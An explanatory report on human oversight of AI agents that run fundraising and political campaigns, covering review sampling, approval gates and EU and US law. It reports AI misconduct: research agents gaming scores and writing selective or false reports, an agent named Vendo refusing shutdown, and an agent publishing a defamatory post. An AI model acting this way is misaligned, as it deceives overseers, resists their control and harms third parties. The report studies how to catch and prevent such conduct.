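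Experienced users let Claude Code run without individual approvals more often than beginners do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic describes a steady accumulation of trust, but notes that the product asks for approval by default, so some of the change may come from people switching to the setting they prefer once they know the product. Blockchain News reports that the time agents worked on their own rose smoothly across model releases, which fits growing trust better than sudden improvements in the models.

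Programmers have better grounds than fundraisers for trusting an agent that has caused no apparent trouble. A bad edit often makes a program fail, so 750 sessions without trouble are some evidence that the agent is reliable. An agent that has sent 50,000 fundraising emails without a complaint has provided weaker evidence, because donors who believe a false claim have no reason to complain.

### Two thousand messages a day

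At 30 seconds each, 2,000 messages would take even an attentive reviewer 16.7 hours to read, more than two full working days without breaks. The charity might instead read a random sample of 100 messages (5%) in 50 minutes.

If 20 of the day's messages are bad and the reviewer spots 70% of the bad ones she reads, the chance that she finds at least one is:

1 − (1 − 0.05 × 0.7)²⁰ ≈ 0.51

She will find a bad message on about half the days. But each bad message has only a 3.5% chance of being sampled and recognised. If the charity holds the sample until she has read it, she stops an average of 0.7 bad messages a day and the other 19.3 go out.

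| Review | Reading time per day | Bad messages stopped, out of 20 | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| All messages before sending, 70% hit rate | 16.7 hours | 14 | Almost 100% |
| All messages before sending, 13.6% hit rate | 16.7 hours | 2.7 | 95% |
| 5% before sending, 70% hit rate | 50 minutes | 0.7 | 51% |
| 5% after sending, 70% hit rate | 50 minutes | 0 | 51% |

The second row uses the hit rate from Anthropic's experiment. The testers there were reviewing commands, so the row is only an illustration, but it shows how much the results depend on the assumed 70%. At that rate, a charity could employ two people to read everything and still send out most of its bad messages.

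Sampling is much better at revealing a recurring fault than at stopping individual messages. Over five days, the chance of finding at least one bad message rises to 97%. If the bad messages all come from a wrong price in the agent's notes, the fundraiser can correct the notes and prevent any more of them, but this will not help the people who have already received one.

Reviewing a sample works poorly for rare but serious mistakes. If the agent sends one dangerous message a day, such as medical advice that could hurt someone, a reviewer with the same sample and hit rate will take about 29 days on average to find the first one. By then, about 28 people will have received such a message.

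A clean sample is also less reassuring than it looks. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong in 100 messages, the true share of bad ones could still be as high as about 4%, or more than 80 messages a day. (This is the upper end of a 95% confidence range, allowing for her 70% hit rate.)

The calculations assume that misses are independent, but a reviewer who believes the false claim that £2 buys a net will miss it every time she reads it. If there is a 30% chance that she believes it, the probability of catching the error within a week is about 70%, not 97%, and having her read more copies won't help. Adding a second reviewer might help if she knows something the first doesn't.

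### What a single message hides

Some problems only appear across several messages. One email reminding someone to donate is harmless, but ten in a week amount to pestering. If a charity reviews a random 5% of its messages, there is only about a 9% chance that the sample will include two or more of those ten. Even then, the reviewer would have to notice that they went to the same person.

In the 2026 AI Village fundraiser, Claude Opus was flooding a small platform with comments. Someone who read a few of them and judged whether they were polite would not have discovered the flooding.

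Coordination is just as hard to detect from one message. An editor who checked the accuracy of one article from the French advertising agency's network would not have learned that the network's other sites had published almost the same text within minutes. Agents can also create a false consensus, in which many invented people appear to share an opinion. A comment opposing a new data centre may be reasonable and well written, but it deceives readers if the same agent has posted 500 like it under different names.

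The records that would expose these problems cover the campaign as a whole.

| Problem | What one message shows | What would reveal the problem |
|---|---|---|
| Repetition | A polite reminder | Everything sent to the same person |
| Coordination | An ordinary article | Texts and publication times across all the sites |
| False consensus | One resident's opinion | A list of the accounts that the operator controls |
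| Harmful targeting | A true statement about a medicine's side effects | How the agent chose the recipients |
| A drifting aim | An advert that brings in cheap sign-ups | Who signed up, and whether they were the intended audience |

IO Factory has such records because its researchers built the whole platform, but a real operator has to collect them from mailing systems, advertising accounts and social media sites. A simple improvement would be to sample recipients instead of messages. The charity's fundraiser could pick ten donors at random each week and read everything the agent had sent them, in order. She would immediately notice the ten reminders, and any promise in one email that contradicted another.

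Such records help only a reviewer who objects to what they show. The manager of a covert campaign already knows that the same people control all the accounts, because that is the purpose of the campaign. Platforms are better placed to act on this. Meta's systems look for connections between accounts, which a reviewer inside the operation has no reason to report. The charity, however, can examine messages and donor records that no platform sees.

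### When the agent writes the report

A busy director is unlikely to read thousands of log entries. She will probably ask the agent to summarise them, so the quality of her review will depend on how honest and complete the summary is. The best evidence on this comes from research agents, which run experiments and write up the results, much as campaign agents test messages and report what worked.

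*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test of two such agents by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips and asked them to invent a better way to train a model. It then compared their results with a recent human method that neither had seen. Adjusted for its slower training, Sol's method achieved 15% of the human method's gain. Fable 5's method brought no real improvement.

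Both agents repeated almost identical training runs, which made it more likely that they would get a good score by chance. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). In its write-up, it mentioned them only in passing and for only some of the measurements. Sol did not mention its repeats at all. Both agents also described their new methods at length, although the methods had little effect, and barely acknowledged the existing work behind them.

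A charity's agent could mislead its director in the same way. It could test fifty emails, pick the one that did best by luck, and report its 3.5% response rate without mentioning the other forty-nine. The number would be accurate, so checking it would not reveal the problem. To spot it, the director would need a list of every test the agent ran.

According to Owen and Bye, the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", but other research agents have made false statements. In *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) had nine agents each write 15 scientific papers on questions scientists had proposed. The agents had to submit their code and experiment logs, and were told that the numbers in each paper must match the logs. Of the 135 papers, 114 failed the integrity check, most often because they described work the agent had never done or gave numbers that contradicted the logs.

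GPT-6 Astra passed on 11 of its 15 papers, GPT-5.6 Sol on 6 and Claude Opus 5.5 on 4. The other six agents failed on all 90 of theirs. A single failed item was enough to fail a paper. GPT-6 Astra was also the automatic judge, so it graded its own papers and may have favoured them.

Whenever an agent stopped working on its paper, the researchers restarted it and asked it to assess its work, for up to five rounds or until it judged the work complete. Lee and colleagues list lenient self-checking among the agents' recurring weaknesses. Asking the charity's agent whether it is sure about its report may therefore achieve very little.

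A check outside the agent seems to work better. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of the field, describes an agent that reported success on all eight tasks when none had passed verification. The gap between reported and verified success closed only when the researchers built verification gates into the system, so that the agent's claim was no longer enough. For a campaign, software could take the donation total from the charity's bank account and the email count from the mailing system. The AI Village agents had no such check when they spent weeks comparing their progress with the wrong total.

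Omissions are harder to detect than wrong numbers. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), a study of papers written by research agents, cites two case studies from 2026 that point to selective reporting rather than fabrication. OpenAI reports in the system card for its GPT-6.2 models (its published account of their tests and safeguards) that they were "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work" than GPT-6 Astra. The blogger Zvi quotes this finding in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

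OpenAI treats inaccurate reporting by its models as a serious fault. In September 2026, it dropped plans to release an earlier model, GPT-6.1 Astra, partly because the model sometimes did not accurately disclose what it had and had not done, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*.

Suppose the charity's agent can't find the list of people who have unsubscribed. It sends the December appeal anyway and reports, correctly, that 12,000 emails went out. The director couldn't tell from the total or the text of the emails that the agent had sent them without the list. The director would find out only if the mailing system recorded whether it had checked the list, or if someone who had unsubscribed complained.

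## Which decisions should wait for a person?

A person should make the decisions that steer a whole campaign and approve irreversible steps, such as contacting a new audience or making a new factual claim. The agent can then send routine messages by itself, as long as someone reads a sample and software pauses the campaign when something looks wrong. Stopping an agent should never need approval. Some bad messages will still go out, but reviewing this way takes a small fraction of the time needed to read everything.

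### Four arrangements

Suppose the malaria net charity runs a four-week December appeal with £2,000 for adverts. Its agent sends 2,000 emails a day, each adapted to the recipient, for a total of 56,000.

| Arrangement | What it can prevent | What it only reveals | Time over four weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every message | Errors that a reader can recognise in one email | Patterns across emails, if the reader happens to notice them | 467 hours at 30 seconds each |
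| Approval of a plan with operating limits | Wrong aims, audiences and claims, and overspending | Attempts to exceed the limits, if software logs them | About 7 hours, all before launch |
| Sampled audit after sending | Repeats of a fault that someone finds | Faults in emails that people have already received | 7 hours for 30 emails a day |
| Automatic stops that call a person | Further harm after a measurable warning sign | That something is wrong, but often not what | About 20 minutes per stop |

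Reading everything would occupy about three full-time employees. Full review makes sense for a dozen letters to major donors or a statement to the press, where the reviewer can stay alert. At 2,000 emails a day, the low hit rates in Anthropic's experiment suggest that the charity's reviewers would approve many emails with little scrutiny.

Approving a plan lets the reviewer focus on decisions that shape thousands of messages. IMDA describes a similar approach at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong that uses an agent to run its payroll. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues an authorisation specifying which records the agent may use, the caps on expense claims and the largest total it may transfer. Separate hardware blocks any action that exceeds those limits. The charity could authorise its appeal in the same way, with a ceiling of £2,000. But limits would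 be less adequate for the appeal than for payroll, which has a correct answer, because an email can stay within all of them and still be tactless or misleading.

A sampled audit is more useful if the charity holds each day's emails until the fundraiser has read 30 of them. If she finds a bad one, none of the batch goes out until she has traced the cause. Suppose again that 1% of emails are bad and that she recognises 70% of the bad ones she reads. If her misses are independent, she has a 19% chance of finding a bad email on any given day and a 77% chance within a week.

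An automatic stop pauses the work and calls in a person when a number crosses a threshold. For example, Claude Code's auto mode goes back to asking the user for approval after its checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, according to Anthropic.

The threshold is hard to choose. Suppose about 6 of the charity's 2,000 recipients unsubscribe on a normal day. If the software pauses the campaign at 10 unsubscribes, it will do so by chance on about 8% of normal days, or two or three times during the appeal. If a fault doubles the expected unsubscribes to 12, the software will pause the campaign on about three days in four. A threshold of 15 would almost eliminate false alarms, but it would catch the doubling on fewer than one day in four. Neither threshold would catch a false claim that donors believe.

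### Ten decisions in the campaign loop

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* explains how the company set rules for an early web-browsing agent based on how much harm an action could do and how easily someone could reverse it. When Dayos sorted its IT requests, it also considered whether a person could realistically review each step. This matters for campaigns because sending an email is irreversible but happens 2,000 times a day.

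| Decision | Gate, and why | What the reviewer must see | Can anyone undo it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aim | Yes. Every later decision depends on it | The aim in one sentence, and what the charity will not do to reach it | Yes, for future messages |
| Metric | Yes. The agent will pursue whatever it counts | Examples of results that count and results that do not | Yes, but the money already spent is gone |
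| Audience | Yes. The text of a message does not show who receives it | The selection rule, the exclusions and 20 sample records | Not for people the agent has already contacted |
| Factual claims | Yes for a new claim, no for repeating an approved one | The claim beside its evidence | Partly, because some readers miss corrections |
| Declared identity | Yes. Readers judge a message partly by its sender | The sender's name and any statement that AI wrote the message | Partly, because trust is slow to return |
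| First publication | Yes. Faults in the set-up often appear here first | Finished messages as recipients will see them, with working links | No |
| New channel or permission | Yes. It increases the damage a later error can do | What the agent could do with it, and when access ends | The access, but not what the agent did with it |
| Larger budget | Yes above the ceiling, no for moving money below it | Recent results, including who responded | Only for unspent money |
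| Reply to a complaint | Yes, except that unsubscribe requests should take effect at once | The complaint and everything the agent has sent that person | No |
| Shutdown | No for stopping, yes for restarting | Before a restart, the cause of the stop and any messages still queued | Yes, though a pause may cost donations |

A list of approved claims makes it practical to have a person review factual claims before they are sent. The fundraiser checks once that £5 buys a net, including delivery, and the agent may then repeat the claim in thousands of emails. Software can hold any email that contains a price not on the list. It is much less likely to catch an email that gives a false impression, such as one with a photograph implying that every donation goes to one village.

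Complaints need a person because the complainant may have found a fault that affects everyone else. An agent that is trying to raise money might treat a complaint as an objection to overcome. Security is another reason, because a stranger's message can contain instructions meant to hijack the agent. IMDA reports that employees at Stability Solutions, a data company, read outsiders' messages before its public-facing agent receives them.

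The control for stopping the campaign should be outside the agent, which might refuse a request to shut down, as Vendo did. The control also has to pause the mailing system and the adverts, because queued emails may go out after the agent has stopped.

There are a few changes the agent should not be able to make, even with approval. Dayos does not let its agent handle about 10% of requests, including changes to security and permissions. At the charity, the equivalent would be the agent raising its own limits or deleting its logs.

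### Counting the hours

The table below applies these gates, the daily sample, the automatic stops and a weekly review of everything the agent has sent to ten donors to the December appeal. The times are assumptions, so a charity would have to replace them with its own.

| Review work | Calculation | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| Aim and metric | One-hour meeting for two people | 2.0 |
| Audience | Selection rule and 20 records | 1.0 |
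| Factual claims | 15 before launch and 6 later, at 10 minutes each | 3.5 |
| Identity and a test of the shutdown control | 15 minutes each | 0.5 |
| First publication | 60 messages at 1 minute each | 1.0 |
| Daily sample | 30 emails at 30 seconds each, for 28 days | 7.0 |
| Ten donors' full histories | One hour a week | 4.0 |
| Complaints | 2 a day at 5 minutes each | 4.7 |
| New channel and larger budget | One request for each, at 30 minutes | 1.0 |
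| Automatic stops | 3 at 20 minutes each | 1.0 |
| **Total** | | **25.7** |

About seven of these hours come before launch, and the rest average 40 minutes a day. At £20 an hour, the whole plan would cost about £510 in staff time, while reading every email would cost about £9,300, more than four times the advertising budget.

The plan is still a compromise. The fundraiser's daily samples will include only 840 of the 56,000 emails. If 1% of the emails are bad, about 560 will be bad, and nearly all of those will go out unless most of them share a cause that she can find and fix.

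### Does review cancel the gain in speed?

An agent that has to wait for people loses some of its advantage, but this plan keeps most of the labour saving. The advertising trial would also have kept most of it, since even ten hours of review is far less than the 31 to 62 hours Liapakis estimates a human media buyer would have spent.

Frequent interruptions can slow work. Anthropic reports that business customers who use auto mode complete about 25% more code changes, though those who chose it may already have been more productive.

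An approval that takes five minutes can hold up a campaign for a weekend if the only reviewer is away. IMDA recommends that systems block an action by default when nobody is available to approve it, which is safer but lengthens the delay. The AI Village fundraisers faced such a delay when a fault lost their requests for approval. The charity needs a deputy reviewer and an agreed time for answering requests.

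Most of the decisions in the table can wait a day with little harm. Testing whether one email is slightly better than another can take weeks, so an extra day to approve the change hardly matters. Speed matters more after a flood or a malaria outbreak, when the charity may want to send an appeal within hours. It can prepare by approving a set of claims and an audience in advance.

### Published guidance

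IMDA's framework for agentic AI, announced by Singapore's digital ministry in *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (MDDI, 2026), recommends human approval for high-stakes actions, irreversible actions and unusual behaviour. It also recommends approval for anything else the user chooses to control, such as purchases above a certain amount.

IMDA's examples of irreversible actions include sending communications, but it leaves organisations to define their own checkpoints and considers continuous human oversight of everything agents do impractical at scale. A literal reading of that example would require a person to approve all 56,000 emails, which IMDA does not seem to intend.

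OpenAI's *Computer use*, a guide for developers whose agents operate software through its screens and buttons, is stricter. An agent should ask the user for permission immediately before it sends or posts anything, makes a payment or changes account permissions. For less risky steps, such as logging in to a site that the user asked it to visit, permission in the original request is enough. The user must personally carry out a few steps, such as the last stage of changing a password.

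OpenAI allows an agent to ask for approval of several risky actions at once if they are imminent and well defined, but not to include unclear future steps. The fundraiser could approve 2,000 finished emails together, but her approval on 1 December could not cover emails that the agent will write on 20 December. Holding each day's batch for her approval roughly satisfies this rule, although she will have read only 30 of the emails she releases. OpenAI's guide is mainly about agents that act for one user, who might send ten messages a day rather than 2,000.

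Some people already require human review when an agent's work will reach others. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes Kai, an engineer who uses automatic approval for all his coding. But when the agent reviews a colleague's code on his behalf, he checks the review before it goes out.

IMDA recommends that an agent's requests for human review be short and make the risk clear, with more detail where it helps. At the charity, a request might read: "New claim: £5 buys a net. The supplier's latest invoice gives £4.60, including delivery." For high-risk actions, IMDA suggests requiring reviewers to give a written reason for their decision. It also recommends tracking how often reviewers reject or change an action and how long they take. If the fundraiser clears 30 emails in two minutes, she has probably not read them.

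Permissions can outlast the reason for granting them. OpenAI's coding agent Codex asks before it uses an app for the first time, but the user can choose "Always allow". Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy asks again in each new session for permission to edit files, according to IMDA. Permissions that expire suit a campaign better, because the agent should not still have access in March to a channel the charity opened for December.

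An agent may also fail to ask for confirmation. In tests for OpenAI's *ChatGPT Agent System Card* (2025), an earlier agent asked in 91% of the cases where it should have, which OpenAI considers an underestimate. For high-stakes communications the figure was 99.9%. Even at that rate, an agent that had to ask before each of 56,000 emails would send about 56 without asking. The mailing system should therefore block any email that needs confirmation until a person has given it.

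The same agent had a "watch mode" for sensitive sites such as email accounts. In this mode, the agent paused whenever the user became inactive or left the conversation, so it could not have run a campaign overnight.

### The newsletter trial

Having a person approve every advert would probably not have saved Liapakis's trial. The adverts were whiteboard sketches that offered growth marketers a free skills pack, and nothing in them suggested that cleaning companies would sign up.

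Requiring a person to approve the metric before launch would have been more useful, because someone would have had to define a qualified subscriber and decide how to check for one. The agent could also have needed approval on day 12, when it raised the daily budget because leads were cheap. The cost figure alone would have given the reviewer good reason to approve the increase, but if they had also seen ten recent sign-ups, they might have found the problem four days earlier.

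Regular checks of the sign-ups would probably have exposed the problem on day 4. If the agent spent its full daily budget, it spent about $640 on adverts between then and day 16. Finding the problem earlier would have left more money for other ideas, though it might not have rescued the campaign, because Meta did not show most of the adverts that the agent later wrote to put off unsuitable readers.

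The trial's worst results came after Liapakis changed the sign-up form himself, for every visitor at once and with no reviewer. He was not reviewing anything the agent had proposed, so these results are not evidence against human review. If anything, they suggest that people's changes should go through the same gates as the agent's.

Also, no one knows what would have happened with the old form. The cost per lead might have risen anyway as the adverts ran out of interested people in a small Australian market. With spending of $50 or $60 a day, a cost of more than $50 per lead means about one sign-up a day, so the spike depends on a handful of people.

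In a controlled comparison, Liapakis would have randomly shown half the visitors the old form and half the new one over the same days, then compared the number of suitable subscribers from each group. That would still have tested only one change to one form. To find out whether checkpoints improve campaigns, researchers would have to randomly assign checkpoints to some of a large number of similar campaigns, then compare the results and the complaints. No such experiment seems to have been published.

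### The matplotlib case

To protect Scott Shambaugh, the operator needed a narrow limit, such as a ban on the agent publishing anything about a named person without approval. Reviewing the agent's code would not have prevented the attack on him, because the attack was in a blog post. The proposed code change was for a minor performance improvement that the project had labelled a "good first issue", according to Willison (2026). Reviewing only the agent's first blog post would also have missed the attack if an earlier post was harmless.

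A daily audit would have been too late to stop the agent from publishing its attack. Shambaugh's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* uses public activity records to show that the agent posted it 8 hours into 59 hours of continuous work. Deleting the post would not have fully repaired the damage either. In The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*, Shambaugh says that roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent.

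It is less certain that the operator would have refused to publish the post. The operator called the project a "social experiment" and mostly sent the agent brief messages such as "Respond how you want." The operator says they told the agent to act more professionally after it reported negative feedback. The agent kept running for six days after the attack appeared. Someone who tolerated the post afterwards might well have approved it beforehand. But a gate would have blocked the post until the operator answered, and this operator paid so little attention that it might have sat unpublished for days.

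The operator should also have treated any change to the agent's instructions as a request for a new permission, because an agent that can rewrite its instructions may loosen its own limits. The file that described this agent's personality, reproduced by The Decoder, invited the agent to update it as it learned who it was. IMDA's advice for OpenClaw, the software that ran the agent, includes trying forbidden actions before deployment to see whether the restrictions hold, and not leaving the agent unsupervised for long periods.

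### Checks from outside

Requiring human approval protects the public only if the reviewer objects to deceiving it. In an organisation that intends to deceive people, such as the NCRI-aligned network, human approval serves as quality control, and more careful review could make the campaign more convincing.

Developers' confirmation rules have the same weakness. OpenAI's guide tells agents to accept permission only from the user and to distrust instructions on web pages or in emails. This protects the user from strangers who try to take over the agent, but it doesn't stop someone who uses the agent to run fifty fake accounts, because that person is the user and will confirm every post.

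Developers can look for deception themselves when a model runs on their own servers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the company monitors all external use of the model with tools. For work inside OpenAI, the monitoring system can page staff, who can stop the work. But the company built this monitoring to catch misbehaviour by the model, and an agent that follows orders to deceive might not trigger it. Developers also need to enforce their usage policies against the people giving the orders. For its 2025 agent, OpenAI promised automated and human review to detect abuse.

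Monitoring a model's written reasoning may also become less reliable. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. A developer may see only part of an agent's activity. The operator in the matplotlib case used models from several companies, and no single company could see everything the agent did.

Platforms can see which accounts act together and how quickly a new account starts contacting strangers, whichever model wrote the messages. They can also add their own checks, such as holding a new advertiser's adverts until it proves who is paying. But a platform can't easily verify a charity's claim that £2 buys a net, because the evidence is in the charity's files.

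An authority with the legal power to demand documents could ask for the supplier's invoice, the agent's logs and a list of the accounts the agent controls. It could also combine records from several developers and platforms. But investigations usually start after people have received the messages, and the authority's powers depend on the country's laws.

Shambaugh calls for rules, which platforms would have to enforce, that make agents identifiable and traceable to their owners. Under such rules, GitHub, where the agent submitted its code, might have been able to contact the operator on the day of the attack. Honest operators such as the charity could comply easily. A deceptive operator would probably claim that a person ran the account, and the platform would still have to detect the lie from the account's behaviour.

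## What human review do laws and platform rules require?

Hardly any rules in the EU or the United States require a person to read a campaign message before an agent sends it. Most rules require disclosure or hold someone responsible for what the agent does. The EU's AI Act goes furthest by requiring human oversight of systems meant to influence elections. That duty starts in December 2027 and will not require a person to approve each message.

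### Human oversight under the AI Act

The Act distinguishes providers, who develop an AI system and offer it or use it under their own name, from deployers, the organisations that use it in their work. A charity that rents an agent is a deployer, and one that builds its own is both. The Act also applies to organisations outside the EU if they intend the output for people in the EU, so a British charity that uses an agent to write to donors in France has to follow it.

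Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers only high-risk systems. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The design must also help the overseer stay aware of automation bias. Article 26 requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

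The duty under Article 14 of the EU AI Act is to have a capable person in charge, not to have someone approve each action. Its only approval rule covers remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people must generally confirm a match before anyone acts on it. For a campaign system, someone who watches the results and can stop the agent may be enough.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, including those for elections, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. A system already on the market by the relevant date is generally exempt until its provider significantly changes the design.

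The Omnibus also relaxed a rule that already applied. Organisations now only have to take measures to help staff who work with AI understand it, rather than ensure that they understand it well enough.

### Which election tools are high-risk?

Annex III of the Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone system high-risk. One entry covers systems intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote. It excludes systems whose output people do not see directly, such as tools for running a campaign's administration and logistics.

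The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that influence must be the system's purpose, not a side effect. The system does not have to succeed, and persuading people to stay at home counts as influencing their vote. Applying the draft to some likely campaign tools gives these results.

| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
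| Chatbot that argues for a candidate | Yes | It talks to voters in order to persuade them |
| Chatbot that gives polling times for an election authority | No | It is politically neutral |
| Agent that writes and posts campaign messages | Probably | Voters see its output, and it aims to win their votes |
| Tool that drafts messages for a party to review and deliver | No | It does not spread the text itself |
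| Tool that schedules rallies and volunteers | No | Voters do not see its output |

The posting agent is the hardest to classify because no example in the draft matches it exactly. But the European Commission treats linked agents as one system if together they serve a high-risk purpose, so a party could not escape the rules by having one agent write the posts and another publish them.

Classification depends on what the system is for, so a provider cannot make a system low-risk simply by requiring human involvement. If a campaign manager clicks "approve" and the agent then posts the message, the system is probably still high-risk, but the same model may count as a drafting tool if she copies the text and posts it herself. This is an odd boundary, since she might read the text no more carefully when she posts it herself.

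Many campaigns will use a general-purpose agent whose provider never intended it for elections. Under Article 25, an organisation that gives such a system a new, high-risk purpose takes on the provider's duties. A local party that uses a coding agent to try to win votes could therefore become responsible for meeting the human oversight requirements in Article 14, probably without realising it.

The exception for unseen tools is wide. The draft's examples include software that chooses which topics a campaign should focus on, so an agent could make much of a party's strategy without counting as high-risk. *Intentionality Unlocked*, an analysis by the European Partnership for Democracy (EPD), objects to a similar gap for software that analyses voters' data, and argues that such software should count as high-risk if its results feed directly into messages to voters. That would fit the entry's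 purpose better, because the choice of which voters to frighten, and about which issues, can matter more than a message's wording. EPD expects the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

None of this covers the charity's appeal or Liapakis's newsletter adverts, because neither is about voting. The entry is also not meant to stop covert foreign campaigns, which the European Commission leaves to other laws.

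### What an agent must disclose

Article 50, which has applied since 2 August 2026, affects far more campaigns. Providers must design their systems so that people who deal with them directly know they are dealing with AI. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026), an agent must also disclose on whose behalf it acts. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

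An agent can meet the duty by putting a clear AI label at the top of an email. A line in the terms and conditions is not enough, nor is calling the agent an "assistant". If the provider cannot predict whether an agent will contact people, it must build the agent to identify itself whenever such contact is reasonably likely. Most of the agents that Staufer and colleagues catalogued do not disclose by default that they are AI, so their providers may have had to change them for the EU.

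It is less clear whether a bulk appeal counts as dealing directly with someone. To meet that test, the European Commission requires the system to be capable of a two-way exchange, though the AI may start it and a single exchange is enough. The duty would cover an agent that sends the December appeal and answers donors' replies, but might not cover a mailing that nobody can answer.

Human review can remove the need for this label only if a person properly reviews the AI's text and sends it as the main correspondent. Having someone who could step in is not enough. The charity's plan would not qualify because the fundraiser reads only a sample and the agent sends the emails.

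Providers must also put machine-readable marks in AI-generated text, images, audio and video. Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to comply. These marks can help a platform or an investigator, but a donor reading an email will not see them.

### What kind of review would count?

Article 50 also requires deployers to label deepfakes, and to disclose that AI generated or altered a text if they publish it to inform the public on a matter of public interest. The disclosure rule for text doesn't cover private correspondence, or ordinary advertising copy unless it makes claims about subjects such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. It would cover an article about malaria policy on the charity's website.

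The deployer can leave the label off such a text if a person has reviewed it or exercised editorial control over it, and if a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. This is the closest thing in the Act to a rule about reviewing campaign messages, but the deployer can label the text instead of having it reviewed.

Under the European Commission's standard, someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement must deliberately examine the substance and at least check the facts. A spelling check, an automated review, a written editorial policy or a cursory approval does not count. People readily approve routine requests, so a record showing that an editor cleared each article in four seconds would be evidence against the deployer.

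Auditing a sample of articles would not meet this standard for the articles that nobody read. An agent also could not keep improving an approved article by itself, because any substantive change by AI after the sign-off cancels the exception. If an agent tests ten variants of an article, each variant would need its own review or a label.

Labelling takes much less time than human review. Checking the 8,913 known articles from the French agency's fake news sites for ten minutes each would take almost 1,500 hours. Labelling each one would take seconds, but readers of the supposedly independent sites would then see that a machine had written the articles.

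Covert campaigns can meet the review condition more easily than the condition about editorial responsibility. The European Commission expects the publisher to make the identity and contact details of the responsible person or organisation easy to find, which an operator cannot do while hiding the source. Even thorough review by the NCRI-aligned network's committee would not remove this requirement.

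Review also has less effect on messages that are true but harmful. The supplement company could publish its text about heart medicine on its website without the label once a qualified person had reviewed it, even if that person expected some readers to stop taking their medicine.

Organisations can show that they comply by signing a code of practice, which the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) describes as voluntary. Signatories commit to having suitable policies for review before publication and to naming who holds editorial responsibility, according to IRIS Legal Observations' *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. Organisations that do not sign must show compliance by other means and may face more requests for information.

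### Harmful manipulation and political adverts

Some campaigns are illegal even if the operator labels and reviews them properly. Article 5 of the Act bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation.

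The ban has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the amended text in Eduverse's *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*. It covers techniques whose objective or effect is to distort behaviour, so an operator could break it without asking the agent to manipulate anyone. Proving a breach would still be hard. In the supplement case, an authority would have to show that true statements amounted to a manipulative or deceptive technique, and that they caused patients to stop treatment.

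The EU's regulation on political advertising, which has applied in full since October 2025, requires political adverts to carry a label that names the sponsor and, where relevant, the election they concern. A notice must give further details, such as the amount spent. Advertisers need a person's explicit consent to use their personal data to target these adverts online, and people must be able to find out whether AI helped to target or deliver an advert. In the three months before a vote, sponsors from outside the EU generally cannot buy adverts about it.

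The regulation does not require anyone to review the claims in an advert. An agent could continuously write, place and revise political adverts, provided that the sponsor, consent and notices met the regulation's requirements.

### Rules in the United States

No general U.S. federal law requires human review or disclosure when AI writes a campaign message. Older laws apply to the message whether a person or an AI wrote it.

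The main law for commercial adverts is the ban on deceptive practices, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces. Advertisers must have a reasonable basis for a factual claim before they publish it. This requirement is similar to the list of approved claims proposed for the charity, but the law does not require a person to check each advert against the evidence. Since October 2024, an FTC rule has also banned fake reviews, including those written by AI. The FTC has little authority over genuine charities, whose fundraising is regulated mainly by the states.

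Federal law lets a business send commercial email to strangers without their consent, but it must identify itself truthfully and stop when a recipient asks. If an agent lost its list of unsubscribers and emailed them again, its operator would be breaking the law, even if every email was accurate.

Political messages have more protection because of the constitutional right to free speech. In September 2024 the Federal Election Commission decided not to write special rules for AI, saying that an existing ban on fraudulently misrepresenting a candidate applies whatever technology someone uses. Many political adverts must also name who paid for them.

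California's bot law, in force since 2019, forbids using a bot to mislead people about its artificial identity in order to sell them something or influence their vote. Operators can comply by clearly disclosing the bot. The law defines a bot as an account where all or substantially all of the posts or actions are not the result of a person. An operator who approves every post could therefore argue that the account is not a bot, even if AI wrote them all.

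More than half of the states have also passed laws on deceptive AI-generated media in elections. Most of these laws require labels or ban such media close to election day. In August 2025 a federal judge struck down two California laws, one restricting deceptive election deepfakes and the other requiring large platforms to block or label them. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal them.

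In the best-known enforcement case, thousands of New Hampshire voters received a phone call in January 2024 in which a cloned voice of President Biden urged them not to vote in the presidential primary two days later. The Federal Communications Commission fined Steve Kramer, the political consultant who commissioned the calls, $6 million, and a telephone company that carried them paid $1 million in a settlement. A New Hampshire jury acquitted Kramer of criminal charges in June 2025.

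The $6 million fine was for falsifying the caller's number, not for failing to disclose the use of AI. Soon after the calls, the commission ruled that the law on robocalls covers AI-generated voices, so callers generally need prior consent to use them. Neither rule would apply to the same message sent as text on social media.

### What Meta and X require

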